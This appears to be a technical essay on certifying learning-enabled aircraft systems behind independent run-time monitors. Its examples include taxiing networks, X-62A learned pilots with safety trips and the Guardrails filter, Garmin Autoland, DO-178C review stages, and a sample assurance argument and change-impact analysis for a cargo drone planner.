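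Collins Aerospace put an authority mechanism around a Boeing taxiing network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without machine learning. One uses satellite navigation, another looks for the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third calculates the aircraft's movement from its measured accelerations. The mechanism uses the estimate with the highest confidence. It can let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

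The third monitor can replace the other two only briefly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration would make its estimate wrong by 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute. If satellite navigation failed and the painted line was hidden for that long, the mechanism would have to stop the aircraft or risk missing a real deviation.

To test the arrangement, Collins used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no totals for interventions, needless stops or missed deviations, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can catch a bad network but not how reliably it does so.

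Like *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Cofer questions whether the monitors can be simpler to verify than the network. Here they probably can, because they don't need to be as accurate. A monitor accurate to a few metres can keep an aircraft on a wide runway, while the network has to follow the line much more closely. But if the conventional estimates became accurate enough to steer by, there would be little reason to keep the network.

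NASA's Ames Research Center studied a similar system in a simulator. The system's monitor could switch to another learned network before resorting to a conventional fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compared two networks when dirt covered part of the camera lens. The first was better overall but steered badly if the dirt was in certain places. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor would switch to it when it detected dirt in a place that affected the first.

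The monitor's rules also cover time of day and image quality. In one example, the image must be blurred for 10 seconds before the monitor switches networks, so that it does not keep switching back and forth. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 50 m in that time, and with an uncorrected heading error of two degrees it would drift 1.7 m, which is past Boeing's limit. A rule like this can improve performance, but the aircraft still needs a faster check to protect it.

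He and Schumann treat the second network as safe once the monitor confirms that conditions suit it. They base this on a statistical analysis of simulated runs, which provides weaker assurance than a proof or an ordinary assured fallback. They report no rate of interventions or missed errors.

Boeing has since demonstrated a learned taxiing system on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan at Ames, as part of a project with EASA on what regulators should require (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). Boeing (2025) expects pilots to monitor automatic taxiing constantly, as they do an autopilot. All of these taxiing systems are experimental, and none is approved for ordinary service.

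### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned proposers have flown on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. In December 2022, four teams in a DARPA project used it to fly programs that had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated engagements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe, and developers had to add them before the flights.

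The aircraft already had an authority mechanism from the 1990s, a set of "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school did not change this mechanism when it installed the learned programs. Its chief test pilot said the tests were no riskier than ordinary F-16 flights, even though the programs were "completely unproven".

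The arrangement let the developers work quickly. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, reports that they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Airliner developers could not change Level A software nearly that fast.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to step in.

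DARPA's programme manager said that during the 21 flights before the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to take over from the learned programs. With 95% confidence, this shows only that they would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of such flights. It also does not show how often the automatic safety trips came close to acting, or what would have happened without them.

A newer mechanism, Guardrails, intervenes more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests on the X-62A in September 2024. Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180°, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

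command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how sharply Guardrails takes over as the margin h shrinks. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has nearly full control; as h falls to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes full control. If the pilot commands 4g and the backup commands 1.5g, a λ of 0.7 gives the aircraft 2.25g. Guardrails needs no optimisation during flight, unlike a filter that searches for the closest safe command.

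Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, inside a boundary and between 0.2g and 4g, in various combinations. Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot tried to break these limits. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary every time, but it exceeded the g limits by a fraction of a g. Guardrails enforced the g limits by simply capping the command, and the aircraft's actual response overshot the simplified model's prediction. A larger margin would probably fix this.

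The filter was gentler than a safety trip, but the aircraft still bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they chose not to.

In all 14 tests, a human proposed the actions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 paper, describes a related filter that bounded a neural network flying a realistic model of the X-62A, only in simulation. Learned programs have flown the real aircraft behind the older safety trips, and Guardrails has flown on it with a human pilot. The Air Force approved both for test flights with safety pilots, not for operational service.

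### Garmin Autoland and when the division is needed

Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft if its pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, tells air traffic control what it is doing, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway. The FAA first certified it on the Piper M600 in 2020, and it became available on more types of aircraft in 2026. In December 2025, it landed a King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, its first completed landing in a real emergency. The two pilots on board chose to leave it in control.

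Autoland does more than most of the experimental systems, but its developers wrote it as conventional software with stated requirements. The FAA approved the complete function as part of each aircraft, without relying on a small mechanism to guard an unassured planner. The task is broad, but engineers can write down the criteria for a good answer: a long enough runway, enough fuel to reach it, acceptable wind and a path clear of terrain.

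The division is therefore most useful when the proposer cannot go through ordinary approval but engineers can specify the danger and how to avoid it. Nobody can write complete requirements for a pilot or for dogfighting software trained by machine learning, but the ground and the aircraft's ability to pull up are easy to describe. The division also helps when the proposer changes too often for full approval each time, as on the X-62A. If engineers can specify the whole task and the software rarely changes, approving the function directly avoids the wrongful refusals and conflicts that a separate mechanism can introduce.

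Autoland could also make the division more practical, because it already does for some light aircraft what an uncrewed airliner's recovery function would have to do. Its certification would not automatically carry over to airliners, because the rules for light aircraft allow more frequent catastrophic failures. Autoland is also meant for rare emergencies, when controllers can move other traffic out of the way. They could not keep doing so if a fleet's learned planners failed every day.

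## What reviewers examine, and what an update reopens

Garmin could show the FAA written requirements for everything Autoland does. A company with a learned planner cannot, so it has to persuade reviewers to base most of the safety case on the authority mechanism. It needs to do this early, because the review of aircraft software starts with a plan.

### From the plan to the accomplishment summary

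In the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), a company proposes how its software will meet the rules, and the regulator agrees or objects. *PSAC Sample* (2023), a checklist for such plans, covers the system's functions, processors and safety features and the proposed assurance level of each function. It emphasises safety and partitioning, including what the programs share and how the computer schedules them. A company with a divided system would use the plan to explain which programs can reach the actuators and why the planner can have a lower assurance level than the mechanism. An uncrewed aircraft must also satisfy airworthiness rules that refer to a "pilot" or "flightcrew". ASTM's *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* covers how designers can meet the intent of those rules.

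Regulators once found that many projects were not following the software standard and that different authorities assessed them differently. They responded with four reviews, called stages of involvement, which the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describe:

| Stage | When it happens | What reviewers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | The company has finished and checked its plans | Would following these plans meet every objective, and does the safety assessment support the proposed levels? |
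| 2. Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code are ready | Does the code trace to detailed requirements, and do those trace to the system's requirements? |
| 3. Verification | At least half of the tests and other checks are ready | Do the tests cover the requirements and the code? |
| 4. Final | The final version is built and checked | Does the finished software meet every objective? |

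Some projects combined stages and others needed extra reviews. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. The 2018 version no longer lists the four stages, though engineers still use the names.

At the end, the company submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which reports what the company did, where it departed from the plan and which problems remain. An inspector also confirms that the approved version is the one on the aircraft. For a neural network, this check has to include the file of weights.

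Reviewers examine a sample of the work, and the FAA calls sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and follow it through the design and code to the test results. If a team could follow 1,500 lines of code this way in one visit, it would cover a tenth of a 15,000-line program, the size of the safety software on ESA's cargo ship, but only 0.15% of a million-line planner.

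### The second team on a space project

NASA holds milestone reviews of a spacecraft's requirements, its preliminary and critical designs, and its readiness for testing and flight. After each review, managers decide whether the project may continue. The independent verification and validation team works during and between these reviews. It chooses its own methods, reports to different managers and has a budget that the developers do not control.

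NASA's *HR-39* gives guidance on functions that a crewed spacecraft must be able to perform without help from Earth because losing them would be catastrophic. It recommends including the independent team in reviews, inspections and technical meetings so that developers get its comments while they work. The team does its own analysis and testing to confirm that the autonomous functions meet their requirements. The project's software assurance staff review the safety of every software change and defect, watch safety-critical tests, and check that the tests cover all safety-critical code or that the developers have justified any gaps.

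In aviation, independent checkers may be the developers' colleagues, but an outside regulator can refuse approval. A space project's second team has more time to look for mistakes, but the agency that wants to fly the mission decides what to do about them.

### A sample argument for a cargo aircraft

A company could meet every objective in DO-178C without explaining in one place why the aircraft is safe. A structured assurance argument provides that explanation by breaking a top claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence that a reviewer can examine. DO-178C does not require such an argument, but it suits a divided system because reviewers can see which evidence depends on the planner. Cofer used a tool called Resolute to build one for the taxiing network at Collins Aerospace, including claims about the variety of monitors and the correctness of the program that chose between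 them. Collins describes its wider aim as producing arguments that a computer can check.

Suppose a learned planner chooses the route of an uncrewed cargo aircraft over thinly populated hills. If the monitor rejects a proposal, the recovery function climbs or turns away, then circles at a safe height. If the planner still produces no acceptable route, the recovery function flies to one of three stored airfields and lands, using an autopilot approved through the ordinary process. The regulator has agreed to Level A for the mechanism and Level C for the planner.

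The top claim is that the aircraft stays within its approved airspace and clear of terrain until it lands. It rests on six others:

| Claim | Main evidence | Mentions the planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: the monitor's rule correctly describes the approved airspace and the required clearance from terrain | Hazard analysis; comparison of the formula with the regulator's approval | No |
| Contracts: some part of the aircraft guarantees everything the mechanism assumes | Contract checks by a tool; measurements of weight, thrust and delay | No |
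| Code: the mechanism permits only actions that keep the aircraft in the recoverable set | Proofs; traces to requirements; tests on the flight computer | No |
| Independence: the planner cannot bypass, alter or delay the mechanism, and no shared cause can make both fail | Partitioning analysis; wiring inspection; attacks from the planner's partition; search for common causes | Yes |
| Sensors: position, height, speed and the terrain map are accurate within stated limits | Sensor tests; records of how the map was made; comparison flights | No |
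| Recovery function: it can keep the aircraft safe from anywhere in the recoverable set and land it | Proof about the set; flight tests at the worst permitted weight and wind; the autopilot's existing approval | No |

Only the independence claim mentions the planner. To check it, reviewers need to know which memory, data and wiring the planner can reach, but not how it chooses a route.

The airspace boundary shows how the claims fit together. An aircraft flying at speed v and banked at angle φ turns in a circle of radius v²/(g tan φ), which is 2.19 km at a top speed of 100 m/s and a bank of 25°. In the worst case, the aircraft is heading straight for the boundary with a 15 m/s wind behind it. If it takes three seconds to react and roll into the turn, it travels 345 m in that time and another 2,726 m towards the boundary before it starts to move away. Adding 50 m for position error, the monitor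 must intervene 3.12 km from the edge. None of these figures depends on the planner's judgement. The contracts support the three seconds, the sensor tests support the 50 m, and the recovery tests support the turn.

To quantify the risk that remains if one of the six claims is false, the company needs a seventh claim, supported by test hours, about how often the planner makes a dangerous error.

### What remains to review about the planner

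None of the six claims shows that the planner chooses useful routes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), the first edition of F3269, calls for the manufacturer to design, test and validate the complex function so that it does its job. It also treats repeated use of the recovery function in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. Reviewers should therefore see how often the planner triggers interventions, and how many of those were wrongful refusals.

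Frequent refusals also create work for people. Suppose the monitor refuses a route once every 20 flight hours, nearly always because it assumes a stronger wind than the aircraft meets. A person supervising ten aircraft would have to handle a refusal every two hours. That may be manageable, but reviewers need to see it tested with real supervisors, including when two aircraft need attention at once.

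Mission performance is mostly the operator's concern, unless bad routes use up fuel or keep sending aircraft to the same small airfield. Reviewers also need to look at security. If the six claims hold, an attacker who takes over the planner cannot fly the aircraft out of its airspace, but could trigger refusals until every aircraft in the fleet has landed. An attacker who can load a false terrain map could defeat the mechanism, so the maps and boundaries need at least as much protection as the planner.

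The top claim leaves out other aircraft, ice, thunderstorms and dangerous cargo. The company needs separate protection against each of these. Protection against other aircraft must also cover the recovery function, which could climb or turn into their path.

### Three changes and the evidence they reopen

When developers change approved software, they use a change-impact analysis to determine what the change affects and which checks to repeat. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells companies to summarise the results in the plan or the accomplishment summary. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that the analysis should cover changes to tools, processors, configuration data and interfaces as well as code. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, developers following ARP4754B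 classify each element as unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, or new.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The FAA's 2011 guidelines ruled out counting lines of code to decide whether a change was minor, and listed safety monitors and partitioning among the parts where a significant change could harm safety. On the cargo aircraft, one new number in the monitor could need more review than millions of new weights in the planner.

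| Evidence | Retrained planner | New position sensor | New route area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Stands | Stands | Reopens: new boundaries and hazards |
| Contracts | Stand | Reopen: new error and delay | Reopen: new wind, temperature and altitude |
| Code | Stands | Reopens where the monitor reads the sensor or uses its limits | Stands if only the stored data change |
| Independence | Needs a check of memory, timing and data access | Reopens: new shared causes | Needs a check for local causes, such as radio interference |
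| Sensors | Stand | Reopen | Reopen: satellite reception and map accuracy |
| Recovery function | Stands | Needs a check with the new error and delay | Reopens: new airfields and climbs |
| The planner's own performance | Reopens | Reopens if the planner uses the sensor | Reopens |

Most of the evidence for the mechanism remains valid when developers retrain the planner, but they still have to confirm that the new network fits in the same partition and cannot reach any new data or devices, and test its behaviour again. Suppose the new planner saves fuel by cutting corners on its routes, and the mechanism's refusals rise from one every 20 flight hours to one every five. A person supervising ten aircraft would have to deal with a refusal every half hour, even if every flight stayed safe.

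The seventh claim is harder to renew, because hours flown by the old network are not direct evidence about the new one. A claim of one dangerous error in 10,000 hours would need another 30,000 error-free hours. Developers could replay recorded flights in a simulator, but they would have to show that the simulator is realistic enough. An update therefore weakens the probability estimate much more than it weakens the proof about the recoverable set.

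Replacing a position sensor with a more accurate one can make the aircraft less safe. Suppose the new sensor reduces the position error from 50 m to 20 m, but its readings are a second older. The aircraft can travel 115 m towards the boundary in that second, so the monitor must now intervene 3.21 km from the edge instead of 3.12 km. If the planner also uses the new sensor, reviewers must restart their search for common causes of failure in the planner and monitor.

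Moving to a new route area reopens the most evidence, even though it may not change any code. The FAA's 2011 guidelines give the example of a computer approved for small aircraft that fly below 14,500 feet. The same unit needs a new assessment if it is installed on a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet, even though the software is identical. Ariane 5's first flight failed in 1996 because it reused Ariane 4 software that had not been tested for the new rocket's trajectory.

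If winds in the new area reach 30 m/s, the cargo aircraft's monitor must intervene 3.76 km from the edge. With that distance applied at both edges of a corridor 8 km wide, the strip where the planner may point the aircraft straight at either edge shrinks from 1.8 km to 0.5 km. An unchanged planner would probably trigger far more refusals there. Recovery may also need new airfields, and a planner trained over low hills may be outside its operational domain in the mountains.

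The evidence required can also depend on who is below the aircraft. For drone operations that need specific permission but not full certification, EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out a way to match the evidence to the operation's risk. Moving the same aircraft from empty hills to the edge of a city could therefore require stronger evidence. Any of these changes may also need a security review. AIA (2022), the American aerospace industry's trade association, points out that companies now have to consider cybersecurity when they assess changes to an approved design.

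### The hope of updates without recertification

F3269 was meant to avoid much of this work. Cofer says the goal for the first edition was a standard good enough for the FAA to let the complex function, its equipment and its sensors evolve "without requiring vehicle recertification" as the aircraft's operations change. That would cover all three changes to the cargo aircraft. The sample argument supports skipping recertification when the planner is retrained, if the checks above are done, but not when a sensor or route area is new, because either can make the mechanism's assumptions false.

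ASTM describes the current edition more modestly, saying it allows upgrades to the complex function with as few later modifications to the approval as possible. Nagarajan and colleagues, one of whom worked for the FAA, also call this a "stated goal". Neither source names an aircraft for which a regulator has allowed such upgrades, and it is unclear whether any regulator has. NASA slides report that the FAA greeted the research behind the standard as "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", but that praise is not an approval. The closest case is probably the X-62A, whose machine-learned pilots changed repeatedly while the safety trips stayed the same, but only on military test flights.

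Civil rules contain a narrower precedent. DO-178C allows user-modifiable software, which an airline may change without another review if it stays within limits set at the original approval. A company could ask for similar permission to update its planner, provided the planner kept the same partition and inputs, passed a fixed set of tests and did not exceed a maximum refusal rate. A regulator might reasonably accept this for a planner whose mistakes outside the monitored rule do little harm. It would be much harder to accept if the planner also manages fuel or avoids storms, because a retrained network could get worse at those jobs without triggering the monitor.

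### The rule that nobody wrote

A serious drawback of concentrating the review on a small mechanism is that reviewers may examine every line of it and never notice a missing rule. For instance, the cargo aircraft's terrain map might show the ground but not a new radio mast. All six claims could then be true, and the aircraft could stay in its airspace and keep the required height above the mapped ground, but still hit the mast.

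Hazard analysis is the main defence because it starts from the ways the aircraft could hurt someone, not from the mechanism. NASA suggests tracking the percentage of hazards that trace to both a software requirement and a test procedure. This shows when a listed hazard, such as "collision with a mast", has no requirement or test. But the percentage covers only listed hazards, so it can reach 100% even if nobody thought of masts and the aircraft could still hit one. That is a good reason to have a second team draw up its own list before it sees the developers' list.

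Monitoring the aircraft in service can reveal hazards that both lists missed. The monitor's log helps, but it has to record facts, not the planner's explanations. In the system that *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes, reviewers audit the recorded checks and decisions, not a language model's account of what it did. But a monitor without a rule about masts will not log a near miss with one, so operators also need flight recordings, reports from air traffic control and complaints from people on the ground. New European rules already require operators to report drone flights that leave their authorised airspace, according to cyviation's *EU extends mandatory incident reporting*.

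How well this works depends on whether near misses come before accidents. Suppose the aircraft meets an unlisted mast once in 50,000 flight hours, and one such encounter in ten ends in a crash. Twenty aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year would have a 55% chance of at least one encounter in the first year. The first encounter would have a 90% chance of leaving the aircraft intact, and the company could then add the missing rule if someone had noticed how close the mast was.
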